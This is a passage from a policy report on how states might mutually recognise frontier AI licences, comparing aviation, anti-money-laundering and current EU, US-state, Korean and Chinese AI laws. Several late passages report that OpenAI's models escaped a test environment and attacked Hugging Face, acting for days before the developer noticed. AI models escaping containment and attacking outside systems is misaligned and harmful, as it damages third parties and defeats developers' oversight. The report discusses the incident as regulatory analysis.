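The FAA also decided to act before finishing a reassessment. Once it notifies a country of a serious concern, it holds that country's flights to the United States at their current level and stops accepting the regulator's approvals under any bilateral agreement. Belmar could do the same by leaving Kestrel's existing models on sale and refusing new ones while it looked into Arden's regulator. This would harm Belmar's hospitals much less than losing the models they already use, so Arden would be more likely to believe the threat.

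The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline certified in a country whose regulator it distrusts. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018. Trager and colleagues point out that China also ties access to its market to ICAO standards, so a country that neglects oversight risks losing access to several of the largest aviation markets.

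### The Boeing 737 MAX

The biggest recent failure of recognition in aviation started with the FAA, one of the most trusted regulators in the world. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, accepted the design the same month, relying mainly on the FAA's work.

Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Pilots' manuals did not explain it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the final version of the software. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

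| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | China grounded the aircraft, and Indonesia followed. The FAA told foreign regulators that it still considered the design airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU, among others, suspended flights. |
| 13 March | Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States did so later that day. |

Foreign regulators could ground the aircraft without the FAA's consent because each controlled its own airspace. If they had promised to defer to the certifying state, the aircraft would have kept flying longer.

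They were also slower to accept the FAA's judgment that the aircraft was safe again. EASA reviewed the flight controls more widely than the FAA had asked Boeing to, carried out its own test flights and set some additional conditions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, EASA did so in January 2021, and China accepted the changes in December 2021. The two regulators continued to recognise each other's approvals, but EASA announced that it would examine new American designs more closely.

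ICAO's minimum standards and audits were poorly suited to catching this mistake. An auditor who examines a regulator's laws, staff and procedures is unlikely to notice a flaw in one design. Arden could likewise have the best testing institute in the world and still misjudge Kestrel's next model. Belmar can protect itself only by checking some of the evidence, starting with whatever is new or most dangerous, but it would then lose part of the saving expected from recognition.

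Regulators could ground the 737 MAX quickly because fewer than 400 were in service, all at known airports. They also had a first crash to learn from, although they did not learn enough to prevent the second. The first accident involving an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon could kill more people than a plane crash.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on recommendations, and teams of experts from other countries evaluate how well each country follows them. The teams check whether the country has the right laws and, separately, whether its controls work. The second check covers 11 outcomes, according to Trager and colleagues.

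Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" if they have agreed to fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then tend to check payments to and from those countries more carefully, which makes business slower and more expensive. Iceland spent a year on the grey list from October 2019 and tightened its controls to get off it. Iceland is a small, rich country with European laws, yet its supervision had again proved weak. This time outsiders found the problem without a banking collapse.

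The FATF's separate test of effectiveness would be worth copying for AI, but its reliance on peer evaluation might be less so. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on either list in the following two years, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. Members decide by consensus, and listing a powerful country is a much bigger step than listing Iceland. Only a few states are likely to license frontier models, and they would mostly be evaluating allies or rivals. Countries have also often gone many years between full evaluations, which would be far too long for an AI regulator.

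### An International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues' scheme for certifying jurisdictions draws on aviation, shipping and the FATF. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would develop the minimum standards with national regulators. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

The standards could require each state to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and releasing any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, with 10²⁴ operations suggested as an example. The developer would describe the training data, hardware and methods to its regulator in advance, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The second would cover the developer itself, including its security and its record of compliance. The third would cover data centres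 with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse unlicensed developers and report the training of frontier models.

This would address a gap that sales bans leave open, because all three licences apply before a developer has anything to sell. Kestrel could not legally train a model in Arden without a licence, even for its own research. But the proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence use, so Arden could move some of Kestrel's riskiest work into a defence programme and still keep its certificate. The proposal also acknowledges that the threshold would need regular changes. Frontier developers passed 10²⁴ operations years ago, and that threshold would now cover many models far less capable than those at the frontier.

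Besides banning imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, participating states could refuse to export advanced chips and models to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to receive a certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, since each would rather the others bore the cost. The legal requirement would make punishment the default, and a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified state would have to change the rules or risk losing its own certificate.

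The paper acknowledges that this version would take more political will to start, and warns that if a key market left, others might follow and the agreement could unravel. This risk seems serious for frontier AI because so few countries lead the field. The United States can refuse airlines from Bangladesh, which the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists in Category 2, with almost no effect on American travellers. Most countries would find it extremely costly to refuse every product that American or Chinese AI had helped to make.

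They would also struggle to identify those products. Aircraft display their registration, but nothing on a car part shows which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect governments to need better methods. A ban on chip exports would be easier to apply because chips are physical and have few suppliers.

The organization would face a difficult problem with secrets. If its staff inspected leading developers, they might learn how to build frontier models and pass the methods on. Under the paper's proposal, the developers' home states therefore inspect them instead. A state could also recommend a standard based on secret knowledge without telling the IAIO why the standard is necessary. This protects Kestrel's methods, but the IAIO would be judging Arden's regulator without seeing some of the most important evidence.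 The paper suggests confidentiality measures like those that international nuclear inspectors use for intelligence reports, and predicts that they would help but not fully solve the problem.

The IAIO could inspect developers at the request of states with few specialists and leave penalties to the national government. ICAO and its members give similar help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials to correct the problems it found. Such help would address the kind of supervisor shortage that contributed to Iceland's banking collapse.

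A certificate alone would make Arden's products eligible for sale in Belmar, but Belmar could still set further requirements, as many countries do for foreign aircraft. It therefore would not amount to mutual recognition. States that wanted one licence to be valid in every market would have to add a duty like the one in Article 33.

### Private regulators licensed by several governments

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different division of labour, which they call regulatory markets. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would choose its own methods and compete with the others for customers. Governments would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences.

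Several governments could license the same private regulator. Kestrel would then deal with one regulator, while Arden, Belmar and Corvia each checked its work. Belmar would have more direct influence than under the IAIO, because it could discipline the regulator without first persuading anyone that Arden's whole regime had failed. A private regulator might also pay enough to hire scarce specialists, and it might change its tests faster than a ministry could.

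But developers would choose and pay their own regulators, as medical device manufacturers chose and paid the certifiers in the PIP case. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to stop competition from rewarding leniency. Such supervision works best when governments can measure results, for instance by counting accidents. Governments can't learn much this way about catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they would have to judge a private regulator's tests directly. A private regulator with only a few possible clients might also hesitate to fail one.

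The three governments would still need to agree on the outcomes. If Belmar tolerated less risk of cyberattack than Arden, the private regulator would have to apply two limits or enforce the stricter one everywhere. Regulatory markets may reduce duplicate inspections, but they still need a minimum standard.

### Managed mutual recognition

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis uses the term "managed mutual recognition" for arrangements in which the host state trusts the home state only under certain conditions. In *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, Nicolaïdis and Shaffer (2005) argue that recognition is always conditional in practice. Networks of home and host regulators monitor the arrangement, which reassures the host state that the home state has not weakened its rules below the agreed level.

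In 2004 the European Commission proposed mutual recognition without most of these conditions. Its draft law would have let many service companies work temporarily in other member states, mostly under their home country's rules. *Mutual Recognition on “Trial”* (Nicolaïdis and Schmidt, 2007) shows that earlier EU laws had combined recognition with shared minimum rules, limits on scope and some remaining powers for host states. The draft dropped most of this, just as ten new members with very different economies joined. Opponents made the "Polish plumber" a symbol of unfair competition, and the final compromise removed the principle of mutual recognition from the text.

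The EU's experience suggests that states should negotiate the conditions for recognition when they agree to recognition. Seven terms matter most, and several would need to work differently for frontier AI.

**Entry conditions.** A state should show that it meets the minimum before others recognize its licences. In *Implementing MRAs*, Nicolaïdis recommends that regulators get to know each other's systems first and suggests that agreements could include trial periods. A long trial is poorly suited to AI, because after two years Belmar would know how well Arden had judged models that were no longer at the frontier. It would be quicker for both regulators to assess the next few models in parallel and compare their decisions.

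States can limit the scope of recognition to certain products, customers or dangers. Nicolaïdis notes in *Balancing benefits and costs* that they may exclude consumers who lack the information or training to use a product safely. For frontier AI, Belmar could accept Arden's licences for models below an agreed level of skill at cyberattacks and decide for itself whether to approve more capable ones. As models improved, more of them would exceed that level and need Belmar's approval. The agreement would therefore become outdated safely, although it would gradually become less useful to developers.

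**Automaticity.** Arden's licence could take effect in Belmar after 30 days unless Belmar objected. This is a middle option between accepting every licence immediately and reviewing each one from scratch. Belmar would need enough staff to read the file and notice a problem, but far fewer than to repeat all the tests. The two states would also have to agree on which updates need a new licence. Boeing's software changed an aircraft that regulators thought they knew, and frontier developers may update a model many times a year.

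**Residual powers of the host state.** A host state can keep the right to inspect records, require incident reports and punish fraud, as the American derivatives regulator did with foreign dealers. For AI, the most useful right would be to retest a model after its release. New tools and methods can make a model more capable than it was when Arden examined it, so a licence may become outdated even if the examination was honest and competent.

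**Emergency suspension.** In *Implementing MRAs*, Nicolaïdis sets three conditions for a workable right to withdraw: the host state can see whether the home regime is sound, the parties have fair arbitration, and the host state can actually reverse its earlier concession. Nicolaïdis warned in the 1990s that the last condition might fail for imports that arrived by satellite or over communication networks. Frontier models fit this warning closely. Kestrel can close accounts in Belmar within hours, though some users will disguise their location, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. For a dangerous model, Belmar should insist on a right to veto the release of its weights, because suspension after Kestrel publishes them would come too late.

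**Expiry.** If recognition ends automatically after, say, 12 months, Arden has to show that it still deserves it. Without an expiry date, Belmar has to start a diplomatic quarrel to end recognition. But Belmar could also use the expiry date to press for concessions on other matters, as the EU did with its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges. Belmar and Arden could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests for renewal in advance and leaving the assessment to technical staff.

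Each state should have to announce changes to its rules before they take effect. When ICAO amends a standard, Article 38 of the Chicago Convention gives states up to 60 days to report that their own rules will differ, a delay that might be tolerable for AI. The larger problem is that a regime can become inadequate even if neither state changes its law. An agreement should also require a review when models gain a dangerous new ability, such as completing a simulated attack that no earlier model could complete.

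States can trade some of these terms against each other. Nicolaïdis observes that governments may accept wider recognition at the start if they can easily reverse it, as the EU did for professional qualifications in 1989. On that reasoning, states could be fairly generous about models that stay on a developer's servers and should be much stricter about published weights.

### How quickly must an audit work?

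The three-state game gives a rough idea of how quickly auditors would need to notice a weakened rule. With unconditional recognition, Arden gained 2 by weakening its rule, but it would lose 6 in foreign sales if the other states refused the licence. The expected loss would therefore exceed the gain if auditors had more than a one-in-three chance of noticing the weaker rule before the model went on sale.

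Suppose instead that auditors always notice, but only after sales have begun. If sales are spread evenly over the model's commercial life and the other states refuse the licence halfway through, Arden loses only 3. Once two-thirds of that life has passed, the threat of refusal no longer deters Arden, because the remaining sales are worth no more than the 2 it gained. If Kestrel replaces the model after six months, the other states would have to discover the weaker rule and refuse the licence within four months of release. An audit every two years would usually come too late to deter Arden, unless the states could also penalize Kestrel's next model.

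Nicolaïdis found little concrete evidence of races to the bottom, and in *Balancing benefits and costs* attributes this partly to regulators' expectation that other regulators will see what they do. Lenient inspection is harder to see than a repealed law, so auditing a few individual licensing decisions would reveal more than reviewing Arden's statutes again.

### The minimum still has to be negotiated

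All these arrangements assume that states can agree on a minimum standard. If they can, why not adopt a common standard instead? For some dangers, the two may differ little. According to *Balancing benefits and costs*, when one state's products harm people elsewhere, states usually need to agree in advance on rules close to those of the strictest country. The minimum would have to include Belmar's cyber test, because people in Belmar would suffer if Arden left it out. Arden and Belmar would then be arguing about the same dangers and limits on risk as they would when drafting a common standard.

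Recognition would give countries more room to differ on harms that stay within their borders. Arden and Belmar could keep their own rules on privacy, what a model may say about politicians, and compensation for dissatisfied customers. They could also agree on what a safety measure must achieve without prescribing the method. For example, two developers might protect their model weights in quite different ways and both keep out the same skilled attackers.

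Trager and colleagues suggest that a very partial consensus among a few major players could be enough to start, and that trade restrictions could then encourage others to join. ICAO's procedures might also help, because they let the Council raise a standard by vote and let a state that disagrees declare that its own rules differ. But governments negotiated the Chicago Convention with an unusually strong common interest, since nobody gains when airliners crash. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of powerful states diverge more in AI. A government may see a stricter safety rule backed by a rival as a way to slow that government's own developers.

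Negotiators might then be tempted to settle for a low minimum and hope to raise it later. Under a duty like Article 33, a low minimum could leave Belmar worse off than no agreement, because it would have to admit models it can now refuse. A narrow but strict minimum would be safer. Arden and Belmar could start with biological weapons, where they already test for the same danger, and accept each other's findings on that subject alone. Belmar would continue to make its own decisions about cyberattack risks until Arden was ready to test for them.

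## Which parts of today's frontier AI laws could count as equivalent?

As of December 2026, the main frontier AI laws overlap most clearly in requiring developers to write a safety plan and follow it. This overlap would make a minimum standard easier for states to negotiate. The laws differ more on which models and dangers they cover, and on what a regulator can do if the plan is poor. Few require a licence. For now, a state that recognized another's regime would mostly be accepting its disclosure and reporting rules.

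### The laws as they stand

The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission's AI Office can add smaller models to the group. Developers of all these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

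Most of the detail is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can test the model afterwards and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of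 using a model inside the company. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect in January 2027. The amendment moved the act closer to California's law, SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. CSIS reports that the first version of RAISE and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required outside evaluation, and that legislators removed the requirement from both.

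Illinois went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules address part of the conflict of interest in the PIP breast implant case, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the law, so the auditor need not test the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A foreign regulator that relied on these audits would probably see no more than the redacted copy.

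New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither law lets the regulator reject the filing because the model is dangerous.

The European and American laws resemble each other partly because the same people worked on them. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then led work on the safety part of the EU Code, and that Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, contributed to both the Code and a report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. The resemblance makes the texts easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that the measures work, since the legislators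 did not reach them independently.

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. CSIS adds that the government's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But also in June, an export-control directive cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive is part of what ARI describes as de facto licensing. Another state would struggle to judge whether this system was equivalent, because no statute sets out what a developer must show about a model before releasing it.

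The federal government has since obtained more specific promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene independent board committees to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

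South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree defines these systems using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and other criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year.

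China mainly regulates services. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators review the service before launch, so this is closer to a licence than anything in the EU or the American states. But the assessment deals mostly with content, such as politically forbidden material and discrimination. A European regulator would learn very little from a Chinese registration about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

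| Regime | Threshold for main duties | Risk assessment | Outside evaluation | Incident reporting | Security | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Compulsory, with adversarial testing | Expected under the Code, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Compulsory for the model and its physical infrastructure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
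| California | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Under the developer's own framework | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Framework covers unreleased weights | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
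| Illinois (in stages from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | None in statute | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Six companies have promised to hire auditors | None in the December commitments | Companies are to set their own minimum standards for controls | None for broken promises; export controls in June 2026 |
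| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations and other criteria | Compulsory; results go to the ministry | Not compulsory | Developer must have a system for handling incidents | No separate duty on weights | Up to 30 million won |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Compulsory before launch, mostly on content | Regulators review the service before launch | Duties on illegal content and cyber incidents | General cybersecurity law | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |

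### The federal rules that American states will accept

Each of the three American state laws has a recognition clause that lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of a state one. The state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and the state treats it as compliant as long as it does so.

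A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so the state attorney general can still seek a penalty. The CFTC's substituted compliance works in much the same way. Federal guidance may not be binding in itself, but under the state clauses, if a state designates the guidance and a developer elects to follow it, the developer becomes liable under state law for departing from it.

The California Legislature limited recognition to incident reporting, and a federal rule can qualify without requiring any report to the state. New York's clause has the same scope, but *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them with Washington. This adds almost no work for developers, and New York still learns about incidents directly. Belmar could require the same of any developer whose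 home regulator it recognized.

Illinois allows much more, since its clause also covers safety frameworks and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains. But a federal rule must satisfy every condition in Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* before Illinois accepts it for any purpose. The rule must match the state's incident reporting, aim to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A federal law with excellent incident reporting but no audits would therefore qualify for incident reports in California and New York, but not in Illinois.

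No federal measure described so far seems to meet the Illinois test. The companies' December commitments include an auditor, but the published deadlines contain no duty to report incidents. The commitments are also hard to describe as a federal law, regulation or guidance document, because companies made them. The Illinois agency must still designate at least one federal measure that qualifies, while designation is optional in California and New York.

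None of the clauses covers foreign law, or even the laws of the other two states. A developer that reports an incident to Illinois within 72 hours must send New York a separate report under an almost identical rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses cover only federal law to protect the state laws from preemption. If a developer can comply with state law by obeying a future federal law, courts have less reason to find that the federal law has displaced the state's. The legislators were preparing for a dispute with their own national government, so the clauses are only partial evidence that they would trust a foreign one.

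A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would, as introduced, let a developer with a similar safety protocol comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code's safety and security requirements. The developer could also comply by signing a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency or following another state's substantially similar framework. A compliant developer would not be liable for catastrophic harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

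The bill would recognize EU rules without requiring anyone in Illinois to find them equivalent. Officials also would not have to check that the developer kept its promise to follow the Code. That is very little to require in exchange for a shield against liability after a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had already asked California for something similar. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging the state to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI would have qualified by either route, since it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with CAISI.

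Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. His better argument was that some tests need secret information and national security specialists, which a federal agency has and a state government mostly lacks. In its post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) also asked California to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules because they could not easily absorb the costs.

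The case for relying on federal tests is reasonable, but OpenAI asked for much more than that. Its request would have let a developer comply with state law just by signing a document, whatever the developer did afterwards. For a year, California would have accepted a promise that the European Commission could not enforce, because the Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2026. Informing the public was one of SB 53's main purposes, and an agreement to let CAISI test a model would not have done that. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the rules that suited it.

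California did not grant the request. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, recognizes only federal rules, and only for incident reporting. Developers must explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, but following such a standard does not excuse them from any other duty.

OpenAI has adapted to both California's law and the EU Code without either regime recognizing the other. CIO Dive reports that the company's governance framework explains how it reduces risks as California's law defines them, and that the company has also signed the EU Code. When laws are this similar, a developer can write much of its safety documentation once and adjust it for each regulator. Mutual recognition would then help mainly by sparing developers different tests, deadlines and investigations.

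In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a month after its own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the reporter that such rules might be necessary but would burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. If California had declared the EU's rules equivalent in 2025 and then made these changes, it would have had to compare the two regimes again within about a year.

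### Does the EU AI Act allow recognition?

Recital 127 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, endorses mutual recognition of test results from competent bodies outside the EU. The bodies must meet the Act's requirements, and their country must have an agreement with the EU. Under the recital, the Commission should "actively explore" such agreements. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties on their own.

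Article 39, the binding rule, allows the EU to authorize a body from a country with such an agreement to do the work of a notified body. Notified bodies are the EU's independent certifiers, such as the one that approved PIP. The foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European certifier or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Article 39 does not apply to general-purpose models, because it belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as AI in certain medical devices. Notified bodies certify some of those systems before sale. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, under which the Commission supervises and notified bodies have no role. If a company built Kestrel's model into a medical device, a laboratory in Arden might one day certify the device under Article 39, but it could not certify the model itself.

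The Act also gives the Commission no power to declare another country's rules for general-purpose models equivalent. In finance, EU laws give it that power. The EU would have to amend the Act or conclude a separate treaty before the Commission could recognize California's regime.

Existing law allows a narrower use of foreign work. A developer that has not signed the Code may show that it complies by other adequate means, so it could give the Commission the framework and assessments it prepared for California. The Commission would judge whether this evidence showed that the developer complied with EU law. It would not have to decide whether California supervises companies well, and the developer would remain fully subject to EU enforcement.

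### How would California's law fare in an EU determination?

If EU legislators gave the Commission the power it now lacks to recognize foreign AI laws as equivalent, a large Californian developer could ask it to recognize SB 53. The Commission would presumably apply the tests it uses in finance, which require binding rules, effective supervision and equivalent results. It could assess California separately from the rest of the United States, because EU data-protection law already allows decisions about a territory within a country.

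The Commission would first have to choose whether to compare SB 53 with the Act alone or also with the Code. The Act is binding but brief, so using it alone would leave out most of the detail that makes the EU's regime useful. The Code has that detail but is voluntary, and it would be unfair to hold California to all of it when European developers may decline to sign. The table therefore notes where the choice changes the result.

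| Subject | EU rules | California's SB 53 | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Fails as a whole; passes for the models and developers that SB 53 fully covers |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, among others | Weapons, attacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, and loss of control | Passes for weapons; partly fails for cyberattacks; fails for manipulation |
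| Safety framework | Set out in the Code | Compulsory and public | Passes |
| Risks from internal use | Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market | Regular summaries to the state | Passes |
| Evaluation of the model | Compulsory, with adversarial testing | Depends on the developer's framework | Turns on practice |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code; optional under the Act | Disclosure only | Passes against the Act; fails against the Code |
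| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, for many kinds of harm | 15 days or 24 hours, for fewer kinds of harm | Fails |
| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Framework describes protection of unreleased weights | Turns on practice |
| Supervision and sanctions | Power to test and restrict models; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Civil penalties of up to $1 million | Fails on powers; otherwise turns on practice |

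The difference in thresholds is large, but the newest frontier models may well exceed both. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three notable models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. In any case, the Commission could easily limit its decision to models and developers subject to all of SB 53's duties, leaving others under EU rules.

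The dangers each law covers are harder to reconcile. SB 53 covers a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That threshold probably excludes few biological weapons risks that a frontier regulator cares about. But the law covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight". Criminals who directed Kestrel's model step by step against a hospital would be supervising it, so a developer could argue that SB 53 did not require it to assess that risk. The EU's rules have no such limit. An equivalence decision that accepted California's definition could therefore leave out the kind of attack that a host state has most reason to fear.

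On model evaluation, SB 53 requires a developer to describe in a framework how it "approaches" testing for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify any tests or set an acceptable level of risk. A vague framework might therefore satisfy the law. But the developer must comply with its own framework, and California can penalize it for failing to do so.

The Commission could recognize SB 53 only for developers whose frameworks promise the evaluations that EU law requires, including adversarial testing, much as it relied on the internal rules of American clearing houses. California could then enforce those promises. The Commission could also require promises about outside evaluation and the security of model weights. But a developer may change its framework and has up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Recognition would therefore need to end automatically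 for any developer that dropped a promised test.

It would also want evidence that developers run the tests. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved testing. The transparency reports that developers have published since January 2026 would be better evidence, especially if the AI Office compared them with its own evaluations of the same models.

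The EU's and California's incident reporting rules aren't equivalent, more because of SB 53's definitions than its deadlines. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt, the EU Code calls for a report within five days, but SB 53 counts the theft as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while California requires a report only if the disruption also meets one of SB 53's narrower definitions. When someone dies, the usual reporting deadline is ten days in the EU and 15 in California.

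The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. An attack like this that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would count as a critical incident only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules might not cover it either, because they exempt research and testing before a model is on the market, and mutual recognition would not close the gap on either side.

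An incident report that California receives might never reach EU regulators. SB 53 authorizes the state to share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's regulator has broader authority to share them with "other governmental entities". The simplest remedy would be to have developers send reports to the state and the EU at the same time, as New York's rule for federal reports does with state and federal authorities.

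California's law falls short of equivalence most clearly in its regulator's powers. SB 53 gives no agency the authority to test a model or delay its release. It also caps each penalty at $1 million, which is little for a large company. The EU could fine a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

But a fair assessment would look beyond SB 53. The attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, and the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. The suit seeks an injunction and civil penalties. If the court ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models, that would show that California's general law can do some of what SB 53 cannot. If the case failed or took five years, the Commission would have good reason to doubt that the state could supervise a frontier developer.

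The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, so it cannot yet show that its own rules produce the results it would demand of California. In finance, it could compare American clearing houses with European ones that regulators had supervised for years. An early decision on AI would mostly compare what each side's rules are meant to achieve.

SB 53 could also stop applying at short notice. It does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. CSIS notes that the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. A decision to recognize California would therefore have to lapse if Congress overrode SB 53, even if California had changed nothing.

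Even with all these conditions, the Commission could accept large developers' SB 53 frameworks and published risk summaries in place of the corresponding EU paperwork, as long as they covered the dangers on the EU's list. It would keep its own incident rules and its power to test and restrict models. Kestrel would save some drafting and perhaps a few arguments about format, but it would still have to satisfy two regulators.

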